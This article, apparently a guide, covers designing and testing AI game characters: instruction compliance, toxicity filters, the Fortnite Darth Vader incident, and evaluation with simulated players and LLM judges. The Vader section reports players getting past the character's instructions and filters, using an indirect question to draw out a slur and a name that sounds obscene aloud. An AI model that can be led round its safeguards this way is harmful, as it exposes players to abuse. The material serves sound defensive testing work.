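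In a second case, a model broke rules about whose turn it was. *Changing the Narrative* (Verberne, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested six versions of a prompt with gpt-oss:120b, an open OpenAI model. In three separate stories, the model played a murder suspect, a president's head of security and an astronaut repairing a spaceship. Each version was used in ten conversations per story, for a total of 180.

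The basic version contained the character, the setting, a list of events and possible endings, and rules about style. Four other versions each added something to it: more knowledge of the world, rules for moving the story forward, instructions on reasoning and memory, or a detailed personality with emotions. The sixth combined all of these. Verberne then counted the errors in every turn of the conversations.

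All six versions told the model to write a single reply and never to write the player's dialogue or continue beyond its own turn, but it still did both. Extra turns, in which the model carried on as if the player had already answered, were the second most common error overall, after contradictions. In the astronaut story, the version with reasoning instructions often produced more than five extra turns in one conversation.

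With this error, Bram might tell Mei to go right, write her reply for her and then answer it. The game can catch the simplest form by cutting off the model's output at the first line that begins with a player's name, but this isn't reliable if the model continues the conversation without writing the names.

Not all instructions failed in the thesis. The prompt asked for one to three sentences, and replies averaged about three. Length is easy to check, so a game could also enforce it in code by stopping the voice after Bram's second sentence. But this works only if the first two sentences contain the direction Mei needs.

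### Do prohibitions and long lists of rules help?

Neither LeagueBot nor the Leiden thesis shows whether prohibitions help. Every version of Verberne's prompt contained the "never" rules, so there is nothing to compare them with. LeagueBot's main experiment has the same problem, because its prompt had prohibitions throughout. A model breaking a rule doesn't prove that the rule was harmful. Verberne's rules may have prevented many extra turns, had no effect or even made the model more likely to write the player's part by mentioning it.

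An instruction that names an action is more practical than one that only forbids something. "Never mock Mei for missing a turn" rules out one bad reply but leaves Bram to find a good one, while "When Mei misses a turn, give her the next direction" also supplies the good reply. LeagueBot's prompt did both, listing phrases to avoid and then phrases to use instead. Epic fixed the cashier by adding facts about who does what, rather than by forbidding any mention of the kitchen.

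Prohibitions still make sense for firm limits such as slurs, where listing acceptable alternatives would be pointless. The developer should avoid filling the prompt with examples of the insults, because the model would receive them every time Bram speaks. This is a precaution, since none of these studies measured whether quoting a forbidden phrase makes a model more likely to use it.

The evidence on longer prompts is also inconclusive. In Verberne's interrogation story, the version that combined everything had the lowest rate of contradictions, but in the astronaut story it had almost twice the rate of the basic version. The version with a detailed personality had relatively high error rates across the three stories, so giving Bram a long backstory may not help. However, each version was tested in only ten conversations per story, and the versions differed in content as well as length.

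Verberne also suspected that the astronaut story had many extra turns because its prompt listed seven events, and the model might have been moving to the next event too soon. When the list was cut to three, contradictions rose, and so did the combined rate of extra turns and double replies. Shortening a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour, particularly if the removed lines were helping the model track its place in the story.

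Epic Games recommends short, specific and relevant descriptions in clearly separated sections, with some repetition of essential details, but offers no measurements to support this advice. Its *Developing Personas Overview* adds that a very long list of facts can slow a character's replies.

Most of the research on compliance that Leins and colleagues review concerns long conversations rather than long lists of rules. In a 2026 study they cite, by Robinette and colleagues, several kinds of model followed instructions less well as the conversation grew. The study reported that its remedies, which included repeating instructions, improved compliance by up to 79%. Leins and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dongre and colleagues, which found that simple reminders of a goal at fixed turns reduced drift in simulated users. Both results support repeating a few important instructions during play,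 but they don't show how many instructions Bram's system prompt should contain.

The longer the list of rules, the more likely a reply is to break at least one, even if no rule interferes with another. Suppose the model follows each rule in 98% of replies and breaks them independently. Bram would follow every rule in about 85% of replies with eight rules, but only about 55% with 30. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and most would be trivial, such as one sentence too many. Still, the calculation is a reason to keep only the rules that matter and move those that code can enforce out of the prompt.

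Even one well-written rule leaves some risk when a character talks a lot. If Bram speaks twice a minute and insults a player in 0.5% of its replies, it has about a 45% chance of insulting somebody at least once in an hour.

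## Can filters catch what the prompt misses?

Filters can catch many slurs and threats that the prompt doesn't prevent, but they often misclassify banter, and they can't make a cold reply friendly. A filter works separately from the model that writes the dialogue, so it can block an offensive line even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

### Darth Vader swears in Fortnite

On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite. Players could recruit the character to their squad and hold a button to speak to it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated the replies, and the character spoke them in an artificial copy of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice, used with his family's permission.

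According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the update went live at 7:00 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which a streamer swore while asking Vader about food. Vader repeated the swear word and told her that "such vulgarity does not become you". About 40 minutes later, another player showed that an indirect question could get Vader to say a homophobic slur.

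Epic announced a fix at 11:19. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) quotes Epic as saying it released the fix within 30 minutes of the incident. The swearing clip had been circulating for almost three hours by 11:19, so either the fix went out well before the announcement or Epic was counting from a later moment. GamesRadar+ also wondered whether somebody had edited the slur clip. But Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that Fortnite's official account explained what Vader had been replying to and said it had fixed that response too, so Epic evidently accepted the clip as real.

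The model had apparently received the right instruction. GamesRadar+ cites a well-known Fortnite leaker who posted that Vader should "never say or repeat any offensive word". Epic told Game File that its team had built filters as well as instructions, so the offensive words got past both.

Vader swore because the model quoted the player's swear word to condemn it. Apart from that word, the line was as stern and formal as Vader should be, so this was not persona drift. Reminding the model of its persona would not have helped, because a stern character has good reason to rebuke a player who swears.

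### Where a filter can sit

A game can check the player's words, the model's written reply or the finished speech.

| What the filter checks | What it can catch | What gets past it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's words | A swear word that the model might repeat | A clean question that leads to an offensive answer | Little or none |
| The written reply | An offensive word, whoever brought it up | A phrase that sounds offensive only when spoken | One check before the voice starts |
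| The finished speech | Offensive words that the spelling hides | An unkind remark in clean language | Speech synthesis, transcription and a check |

A filter on the player's words could have prevented the first Vader clip, because the streamer said the swear word herself. It would have been less useful against the slur, since an indirect question might not contain the offensive word. The game can run this filter while the model writes its reply, then discard the reply if the filter finds a problem. Fortnite's current characters take in sound directly, so a text filter on the player's words would need a separate transcript.

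This kind of check can also remove too much. If Cole asks "Which lever, you useless goat?" and the filter deletes the whole line, Bram never receives the question. Deleting only the insult would keep the question and leave Bram with less abuse to copy over an hour of play.

A check on the written reply could have stopped both Vader clips if it recognised the words. The delay depends on how much text the filter waits for. Suppose the model finishes its first sentence after one second and the whole reply after three, and each check takes a tenth of a second. A filter that waits for the whole reply passes it to the voice software after 3.1 seconds. A filter that checks each sentence separately passes on the first one after 1.1 seconds, and the game can check the second while the first is playing. But some insults only become clear in the second sentence, after players have already heard the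 first.

Checking the finished speech is the slowest option, because the game has to create the audio and then turn it back into text. But it can catch a name that looks harmless in writing and sounds obscene aloud. PC Gamer reports evidence that this trick worked on Vader too. A version that needs less computation could convert the written reply to phonetic spelling and compare it with the sounds of banned words.

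### What a word list misses

The simplest filter compares each message with a list of banned words. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) puts the delay of such a filter at less than a millisecond. But it misses deliberate misspellings and can't recognise sarcasm, new slang or the context that makes a word harmless.

Context matters a lot in games about fighting. In World of Tanks, "kill that Tiger" is a request to shoot a tank, but "kill" aimed at a player can be a threat. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for the game's chat that uses a simple rule to find the target. When a message contains a toxic word, the filter looks at what comes before it.

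| What comes before the toxic word | Label |
|---|---|
| "You" | Insult |
| "I" | Not toxic |
| A tank, map location or game feature | Offensive, but not a personal attack |
| None of these | Not toxic |

This rule treats "you're an idiot" as an insult and "I'm an idiot" as harmless. It doesn't detect whether the person being called an idiot is a friend who finds it funny. It also fails when the target is only implied, as in "what an idiot". The program applied its rules only when its two language models disagreed, which happened on about 6% of messages. Adding the targeting rule and some other refinements raised its macro-F1 from 0.626 to 0.644.

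A list of English words could also miss many abusive messages in other languages. Cyrillic letters appeared in 6.9% of all the messages but in 22.6% of those that human labellers had marked as hate or harassment.

### Clean words, cold reply

A word list would also let Bram tell Mei to learn the game, because the words themselves are clean.

A classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, might catch the remark to Mei, because the World of Tanks labels include a category for personal attacks on a player's skill. But if the game only blocked the line, Mei would hear nothing and still not know where to go. The game could have the model generate another line, which adds another wait, or play a prepared one such as "Back to the red gate, then right." The replacement might be friendlier, but only because the model or a writer made it so. A filter for toxic language also wouldn't stop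 Bram from saying "Wrong way" when Mei is close to giving up, because the phrase isn't toxic.

### How well classifiers handle game chat

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen compared three kinds of classifier on chat from Dota 2, a competitive team game. A word-vector method turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple program learns which lists tend to come from toxic messages. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually a small one, with extra training on labelled messages. An LLM can also classify messages without extra training if the prompt asks whether each one is toxic. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the scores the researchers reported.

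| Method | Accuracy | Toxic messages caught | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Delay per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (the better of two versions) | 80.8% | 61.2% | About 3% | 35 ms | $0.50 |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 94.3% | 91.8% | About 4% | 100 ms | $5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 79.0% | 84.4% | About 24% | 713 ms | $1,400 |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 91.0% | 90.6% | About 9% | 1,100 ms | About $1,400 |

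DistilBERT did best, but it had the advantage of training on 2,613 messages from the same Dota 2 collection. The word-vector method trained on Wikipedia comments, and the GPT models had no training for the task. The GPT models judged only 100 messages, compared with 654 for the other methods. GPT-4's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 84% to 95%, and the gap between it and DistilBERT may be due to chance. On a second sample, DistilBERT missed a third of the toxic messages.

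Giving GPT-4 five labelled examples lowered its accuracy from 91% to 83%. Giving GPT-3.5 examples raised the share of toxic messages it caught to 93.8%, but about half of the messages it then flagged were not toxic.

These GPT models are now old, and current ones are probably more accurate, but a small classifier may still be faster and cheaper. At the prices in the table, checking 50 million replies a day would cost about $250 with DistilBERT and $70,000 with GPT-4.

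A 2026 competition on World of Tanks chat was harder, because programs had to sort messages into six categories: non-toxic, insults, other offensive content, hate and harassment, threats, and extremism. The best team reached a macro-F1 of 0.70, and Guragain and colleagues' system came third. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (Pulipaka, 2026) describes the system that came fourth out of 35, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that scored 0.62. GPT-4o-mini, given only a prompt, scored 0.41.

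The test contained only eight threats and three extremist messages, so a few messages in those categories could noticeably change a team's macro-F1. For a filter, separating harmless messages from toxic ones of any kind matters more. Pulipaka's detailed results imply that the fourth-placed system caught about 84% of toxic messages and wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless ones.

A filter built for ordinary websites may do much worse in a game. Guragain and colleagues found that a model already trained on toxic web comments scored 0.32, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 0.54. They attribute this to game vocabulary, in which words like "destroy" are routine. But they trained only a small part added to the web-comment model, which may explain some of the gap.

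### Why banter sets off false alarms

In World of Tanks chat, the hardest distinction was between harmless messages and insults. Guragain and colleagues found 340 different messages that appeared more than once with conflicting labels, mostly "non-toxic" and "insult". Copies of these messages made up 17.3% of the training data. The typical message was two to four tokens long, so a friend's joke and a stranger's attack could be identical. A larger model can't tell them apart without information about who is talking and what just happened.

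Sarcasm is hard to read even for a model that is looking for it, and it makes filters both raise false alarms and miss real abuse. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied online communities devoted to otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, its classifier sometimes treated sarcastic complaints about game companies as direct abuse. On Reddit, it tended to miss abuse that relied on sarcasm or the fans' own slang. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a language model missed 24 of 112 toxic posts, and 10 of the 24 used sarcasm or mild derision. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) reports that emotes, the small pictures in Twitch chat, also cause both kinds of error.

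In Bram's party, a filter would be more likely to recognise "useless goat" as a running joke if its input included the recent conversation and whether the players were friends, though an insult between friends can still be hurtful.

### When most messages are harmless

When abuse is rare enough, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate will flag mostly harmless messages. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) analysed 20.2 million messages from 4,452 video game streams on Twitch, where viewers chat while watching somebody play. The language model Phi4 labelled 2.4% of them as toxic.

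Suppose a filter catches 95% of toxic messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. These rates are assumptions, but they are in the range of the better results on Dota 2 chat. At the Twitch rate, 100,000 messages would include 2,400 toxic ones and 97,600 harmless ones. The filter would flag 2,280 of the toxic messages and 4,880 of the harmless ones, so the share of alarms that were right would be

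2,280 / (2,280 + 4,880) ≈ 32%.

About two in three alarms would be wrong, even though the filter judged 95% of all messages correctly. For 90% of its alarms to be right, the filter could wrongly flag at most about 0.26% of harmless messages.

The same filter would do better or worse in other settings because the share of toxic messages varies.

| Where the messages come from | Share labelled toxic | Share of alarms that would be right |
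|---|---|---|
| Minecraft streams on Twitch | 0.7% | 12% |
| All the Twitch streams | 2.4% | 32% |
| *Red Dead Redemption 2* streams on Twitch | 4.0% | 44% |
| World of Tanks training data | 19% | 82% |

The rate of abuse among players may differ from the rate among Twitch viewers, who type while someone else plays. Fuchs and colleagues note that abuse inside games often concerns a player's performance, while abuse on Twitch arises more from the chat itself.

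The 2.4% figure is also uncertain because a model, Phi4, produced the labels. Three games researchers checked 100 of them, and Phi4 agreed only moderately with the researchers, about as well as they agreed with one another. If Phi4 wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, about two-fifths of the messages it called toxic would be harmless.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a filter on Bram's own lines, since a friendly guide should rarely say anything toxic. If Bram speaks 120 times an hour and 0.5% of its replies are insults, the same filter would wrongly block about six harmless replies an hour and catch about one insult every two hours.

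The harm from a false alarm depends on what the game does next. A false alarm does little harm if the game only replaces Bram's joke with plain directions, but players will be annoyed if it mutes Cole for calling Bram a goat. A studio can therefore use a sensitive filter when the response is mild, but should be more careful when the response is a punishment.

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose a series of filters in which a word list and a fast classifier handle the obvious cases, slower models handle the uncertain ones, and human moderators decide the rest. This could work for reviewing players' chat, but a moderator can't check Bram's directions in time to keep Mei from taking a wrong turn. A live character needs a prepared line to use when the filter can't classify a reply confidently.

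### Epic's present safeguards

Epic Games now has to guard against careless or malicious creators of AI characters as well as players. Epic says it adds safety layers and filters on top of the language model. For example, if a player mentions thoughts of self-harm, the character directs them to professional help. Epic's documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these filters, so outsiders can't tell how much better they are than Vader's were in 2025.

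Creators must also follow rules about what they build. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) dates the first rules specifically for AI characters to April 16. They forbid characters that give medical or mental health guidance, characters that play a romantic partner, and attempts to get around Epic's safety systems. Creators who break the rules can lose their accounts.

Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) also apply the general content rules to AI characters. They allow occasional mild profanity but not sexual expletives or hateful language. They also prohibit obscene text with altered spelling, which gets past simple word lists. Demeaning content is banned too, so a creator who wants a rival to taunt players has to judge how far the taunts can go.

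Parents decide whether a child can talk to the characters. Epic Games has a parental setting for both voice and written communication with AI features. Game File reported that access to Vader was off for children until a parent or guardian agreed. Disney, which owns Star Wars, said this applied to players under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that was higher.

Epic told Game File that Vader would also eventually quit the squad if a player repeatedly tried to make the character break its rules, and that player could not recruit it again in the same session. This limits how long somebody can keep trying, but in Bram's party it would also take the guide away from Ana and Mei because of something Cole did.

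Players can use Fortnite's menu to report anything a character says. Epic Games then receives a text log of the conversation and uses it to improve the safeguards. Without a report, Epic doesn't store the transcript. A slur is likely to prompt a report, but a player told to "learn the game" may just stop talking to the character.

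## How can a studio test a character before and after release?

A studio can test a character by putting it in the same situations many times, scoring its replies against criteria written in advance, and having people check a sample of the scores. Repetition is necessary because a model generates its words partly at random and may answer the same message well nine times and badly the tenth. After release, the studio can also learn from what players report.

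Before testing Bram's behaviour, the studio should save the full context used to generate a few of the character's replies and check that it includes the persona, the players' names and the recent events. The studio then needs a separate test for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Test | What Bram must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading sarcasm | The same remark after two different events | Reply suitably to both |
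| Speaking at the wrong moment | Recorded group chats, stopped at points where players agree on whether Bram should speak | Speak at the right points and stay silent at the others |
| Hostility | Hour-long sessions with friendly, teasing and abusive simulated players | Insult nobody and still give directions |

### The same remark after different events

To test sarcasm, the writers keep a remark the same and change what happened just before it.

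| Remark | What has just happened | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana tells Cole "Great jump, genius" | Cole fell into a trap | Silence, or the way out | Thanking Ana |
| Ana tells Cole "Great jump, genius" | Cole landed and found a chest | Silence, or brief congratulations | Defending Cole |
| Mei says "Great directions, Bram" | Bram led the party into a dead end | The correct route | "Happy to help!" |
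| Mei says "Great directions, Bram" | The party reached the right gate | Warm thanks | A defensive joke |

Bram should pass a pair only if both replies are good. If Bram gave thanks for every compliment, one of the two replies to Mei would be right, so Bram would score 50% on individual replies but 0% on pairs.

The test should score what Bram says, without asking the model whether the remark was sarcastic, since the question would be a hint. The writers should also set some pairs aside until the end, because a prompt they have revised 20 times may work only on the examples they kept checking.

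### Replaying group chats

To test timing, the studio can record group chats in playtests and ask several of the players to label each message afterwards as "Bram should answer", "Bram may answer" or "Bram should stay silent". If the players disagree about a message, it is labelled "Bram may answer", and both answering and staying silent count as correct. The studio calculates precision and recall from the messages on which the players agree.

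The test stops the recording at each message, gives Bram the original chat up to that point and lets it decide whether to speak. Any new remark from Bram should be removed before the next decision, because the recorded players never heard it and their later lines would not make sense as responses. This method therefore can't show whether one unwanted remark would have provoked an argument.

The test also needs the original time of each message. If Bram takes four seconds to reply, the studio should judge the reply by what is happening when it arrives.

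### Long sessions, one change at a time

A studio can test for hostility by having three simulated players talk with Bram for an hour. The players are friendly in some sessions, teasing in others and abusive in the rest. The friendly sessions show how much Bram changes simply because the conversation is long. A fourth kind of session, in which only Cole is abusive, would show whether Cole's insults affect how Bram treats Mei.

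The test has Mei miss a turn and say, "I missed the turn again," at the start and every 20 minutes after that. It can also save the context at that moment and generate Bram's reply 100 times. If two of the 100 replies are hostile after an hour of teasing, the studio has found a risk that a single run would probably not have shown.

The writers then change one line of the prompt, such as "match the players' energy", and repeat the sessions. They need many runs of each version. If hostile sessions fall from 6 in 100 to 3 in 100, the new prompt may be no better, because two sets of runs with the same prompt could easily differ by that much. They should also repeat the sarcasm and timing tests, since a change that makes Bram kinder may make it too quiet.

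Changing one line at a time can miss problems that two lines cause together. Instructions to be blunt and to match the players' energy might each be harmless alone, so the writers should also test combinations they suspect.

### Players who follow a script

The simplest simulated player sends the same messages whatever the character replies. *Conversational Non-Player Characters*, Alpi's University of Bologna thesis, used this method with GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. Each model played a scholar, a zombie cook and a goblin merchant, each with a short, a medium and a long prompt. Each combination of model, character and prompt had five conversations of four fixed player messages, which gave 540 answers in total.

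Some of the messages were meant to unsettle the characters. In one conversation, the player told the cook that the food was the worst they had ever tasted, then said it was a joke. In another, the player ordered the character to become a science professor. GPT-4's zombie replied, "Live one, you confuses Maggul. Want boar head? Very tasty!"

Alpi counted every broken instruction or departure from the role as a derailment. GPT-4 had 24 derailments in its 180 answers, the 13-billion-parameter Llama had 368, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama had 481. In 95 of the 540 answers, the model abandoned its role completely, such as when a zombie cook gave a textbook account of Newton's laws. The most common fault, exceeding the 50-word limit, was much less serious and occurred in 307 answers.

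Longer prompts led to more derailments: 226 with short prompts, 292 with medium and 355 with long. But the medium prompts also added rules, such as making the scholar speak in rhyme, so there were more rules to break. The increase from medium to long is better evidence that length matters, because the long prompts added only facts about the game world.

The thesis has limits besides the age of the models. Its counts depended on personal judgement, and no players checked them. A 55-word answer also counted the same as a 200-word one. A scripted player is also limited as a test of hostility, because it can't take offence at a reply or keep pushing when the character starts to lose patience.

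### Players who react

A language model playing Cole can react to what Bram says, but it may be much nicer than a real Cole. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. Both groups played customers of an airline or an online shop and dealt with the same AI assistant.

The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the assistant made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people would object. They also rated the assistant too generously. The researchers combined several measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

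Choosing a more capable model didn't reliably help. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also cites several earlier studies in which simulated users were more predictable and cooperative than people.

These studies involved customers and assistants, so the gap may be larger or smaller in games. But the same fault would make Bram look safer than it is. A simulated bully might apologise as soon as Bram answered kindly, so the test would never reach the twentieth insult.

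A studio can check its simulated players against real ones with a formula that Zhou and colleagues used. If M is how often simulated players do something and H is how often people do it, the similarity is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

Suppose 12% of real players' messages to Bram contain an insult, but only 4% of simulated players' messages do. The similarity is 100 × 8 / 16 = 50. If the rates matched, the similarity would be 100, even if the simulated insults were tamer or less funny than the real ones.

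A simulated player can also slip into the other speaker's role. In *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), one model played a client with a problem and another played a listener. In one conversation, a client who had asked for help with money was soon advising the listener: "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Human annotators found such role swaps in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models.

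The swaps disappeared when the software rewrote the chat history for each model, labelling that model's lines "self" and the other speaker's "partner". Without labels like these, a simulated Cole might start guiding Bram up the mountain. Luo and Laban tested only conversations between two models, and a party of four would need a separate label for each speaker.

### Measuring drift as a distance

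Luo and Laban also describe a way to measure persona drift.

1. Before the conversation, ask the character a few fixed questions and save the answers. They used three: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates it at this stage of its life.
2. During the conversation, ask the same questions again in a separate copy of the context.
3. Use an embedding model to convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.
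4. Calculate the distance between the first answer, a, and the later one, b:

drift = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

You get a · b by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so drift is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

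Suppose we ask Bram how it treats travellers who get lost. The vectors below are invented and have only two numbers each, while real ones usually have hundreds or thousands.

| When | Bram's answer | Vector | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | "Patiently. Even my goats get lost." | (1, 0) | 0 |
| After an hour, in one session | "I'm happy to assist anyone who needs directions!" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 |
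| After an hour, in another session | "I tell them to learn the game." | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 |

All three vectors have length 1. For both later answers, a · b = 1 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, so the drift is 0.2. The bland answer and the rude one get the same score because drift measures how far Bram has moved, not in which direction.

Distance can mislead in other ways. If Bram is rude before the game and equally rude an hour later, its drift is zero. Bram's answers, like other self-descriptions, may stay the same while its behaviour changes. And if Bram words a kind answer differently, the distance may rise even though nothing is wrong.

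A studio can estimate that last effect by asking each question 20 times before the game starts and measuring how much the answers differ. This matters because the effects can be small. In Luo and Laban's experiments, relabelling the history lowered average drift by 0.006 to 0.042. The measure is most useful for picking out sessions for somebody to read, and the studio still needs a separate check for insults.

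### What a high score rewards

The usefulness of a test score depends on what its designers chose to reward. *AnthroDial* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how human-like models are in conversation and includes a section on games. That section has 59 scenarios reconstructed from a game company's in-game chats, 47 of which concern game mechanics or players' accounts and items. Two AI characters talk in each scenario. Each character can prepare a message, choose when to send it, and change or cancel it if something else happens first.

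A simulated clock jumps straight to the next message, so nobody has to wait through the silences. A studio could use one to test Bram, but it would have to add the time the model takes to write each reply. Otherwise, slow replies would seem to arrive on time.

A language model then checks 49 yes-or-no criteria, 29 for each message and 20 for the whole conversation. Each group makes up half of the score. Some faults, such as admitting to being an AI or contradicting the persona, reduce the score to zero. The shares in the table are calculated from the published weights.

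| What the criteria cover | Share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Not joining phrases with commas or packing several into one message | 23% |
| Short, fragmented messages of varied length | 16% |
| Correct use of game terms | 5% |
| Consistency with earlier facts | 4% |
| Responding suitably to emotion | 3% |
| Competitive tone | 3% |

These weights suit a test of whether a character types like a player, but they would not suit Bram. "Learn the game" has no comma, so it would pass the most heavily weighted criterion, while "Back to the red gate, then right" would probably fail it. The test also classes sexual harassment and insults about a player's family as major faults, but only fatal faults reduce the score to zero. A high score therefore doesn't show that a character is friendly.

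Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score of the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested without extra training, at 0.849 out of 1. It reached 0.85 in both roles in only 29% of the scenarios. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.701 and did not reach 0.85 in both roles in any scenario. Much of the difficulty was punctuation, since even the strongest models scored at most 0.54 on the criterion about commas.

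The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, using the same criteria to choose examples and give rewards. Its average score rose from 0.662 to 0.993, well above the scores of the much larger models. A studio could apparently use this method to teach a small model a particular chat style. But the result doesn't show that players would enjoy talking to the trained model. Liu and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ratings only for everyday chat, where the rankings were similar, and not for the game scenarios.

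For Bram, the studio should set its own weights by how much harm each fault does. An insult to a player could fail the whole session, a missing direction could lower the score a lot, and a comma error could leave it unchanged.

### Can a language model judge Bram's jokes?

If Bram speaks 120 times an hour, 300 hour-long sessions produce 36,000 replies, which is too many for a small team to read. An LLM judge can score them all, but the team has to find out which kinds of replies the judge scores incorrectly.

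A judge that does well on one sample can still raise false alarms on another. In *SPASM*, people checked a sample of ordinary conversations and agreed with 97% of the judge's reports that a client had swapped roles. But the judge also reported swaps in 3% to 24% of the conversations with relabelled histories, where people found none. The published scores imply that about 86% of the first sample contained a swap, which left few chances for a false alarm. A studio should check its judge on ordinary Bram sessions, most of which contain no insult, as well as on known failures.

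Humour is harder, partly because models and people rate jokes by different criteria. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied Oogiri, a Japanese game in which people give funny answers to a prompt. Four people rated each answer to 200 prompts, as did GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' ratings agreed with people's only to a limited extent. People's ratings of funniness depended most on whether they could relate to the answer, while the models' depended most on whether it was new.

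The researchers also included answers from unrelated prompts. People rated these 2.38 out of 4 for novelty but only 0.68 for funniness. A judge that overvalues novelty might therefore reward Bram for an odd remark about goats that nobody in the party would find funny.

People also disagree about jokes. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. The LLM judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs. *HumorRank* (2026) gives a more favourable result from 90 pairs, in which one LLM judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. That is a low standard if the people hardly agree, and 90 pairs are too few to rule out a real difference between the two levels of agreement.

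LLM judges agree with people more on some questions than on others. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared the two using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.85 for how acceptable a joke was and how sensitive its subject was, but only 0.13 to 0.19 for whether a character had behaved consistently. An LLM judge might therefore help to find Bram's offensive jokes but be unreliable for checking whether Bram stays in character.

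The wording of the question matters for human raters too. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026), three people and an LLM judge scored a model's explanations of satirical news. The LLM judge was stricter on every question. The people agreed well on whether an explanation had identified the target of the satire, but poorly on its overall quality. A studio will probably get more reliable answers from "Who was Ana mocking?" and "Did Bram insult a player?" than from "Was Bram funny?"

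### Checking the judge and recording disagreement

To check the judge, the studio could pick 100 replies at random and another 100 that the judge flagged. At least three people should rate each reply separately. They should see the same chat and game events as the judge, but not its scores. The random replies show how often the judge misses a failure, and the flagged ones show how often it flags a reply wrongly. If hostile replies are rare, a random sample of 100 may contain none, so the studio should add some known failures.

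A studio may be wise to choose a judge from a different model family than the one behind Bram, in case the judge favours text like its own. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which tested models on explaining jokes, followed this rule. It also found that a single Qwen judge matched human ratings better than a panel of judges did, so adding more judges doesn't always help.

The studio should keep every person's rating as well as the average. Suppose five people rate how friendly two of Bram's jokes are, from 1 to 5. The first joke gets a 3 from everyone, and the second gets 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Both average 3, but two people found the second joke very unfriendly. The studio could decide in advance that a reply fails if two of the five raters find it hostile, even if the others laugh.

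Recording whether the raters know the players also helps, since that affects how they read banter. If the reply comes from a playtest, the most important rating is from the player it was aimed at, because Mei, for example, knows whether "learn the game" hurt her.

### When no insult turns up

Suppose Bram gets through 300 independent sessions without insulting anybody. If p is the true share of sessions that contain an insult, the chance of 300 clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The studio can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but that could still mean up to about 1,000 sessions with an insult in every 100,000.

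For larger numbers of clean sessions, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions.

| Sessions without an insult | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Sessions with an insult in 100,000, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower, even zero. But they apply only if the test sessions resemble real ones. If the 300 sessions consisted of 100 friendly, 100 teasing and 100 abusive groups, the limit for teasing groups alone would be about 3%. If the same simulated players repeated nearly the same conversation, the sessions would not be independent, and the true limit would be higher than the table shows.

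One insult in 300 sessions would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the writers then changed the prompt to prevent that insult, they would have to start counting again, because the earlier sessions tested a different version of Bram.

Running 30,000 hour-long sessions for every new version may cost too much. The studio can instead generate many replies from saved contexts at the riskiest moments, such as Mei missing a turn after an hour of teasing. This finds weaknesses with far less computation, but the studio can't work out the overall rate of insults without also knowing how often such moments occur in real games.

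### What players report after release

Real players create situations that testers don't think of, such as three people shouting over a poor connection. They also play far more sessions than a studio could test. A failure that occurs once in 50,000 sessions probably won't appear before release, but it could happen every day in a popular game.

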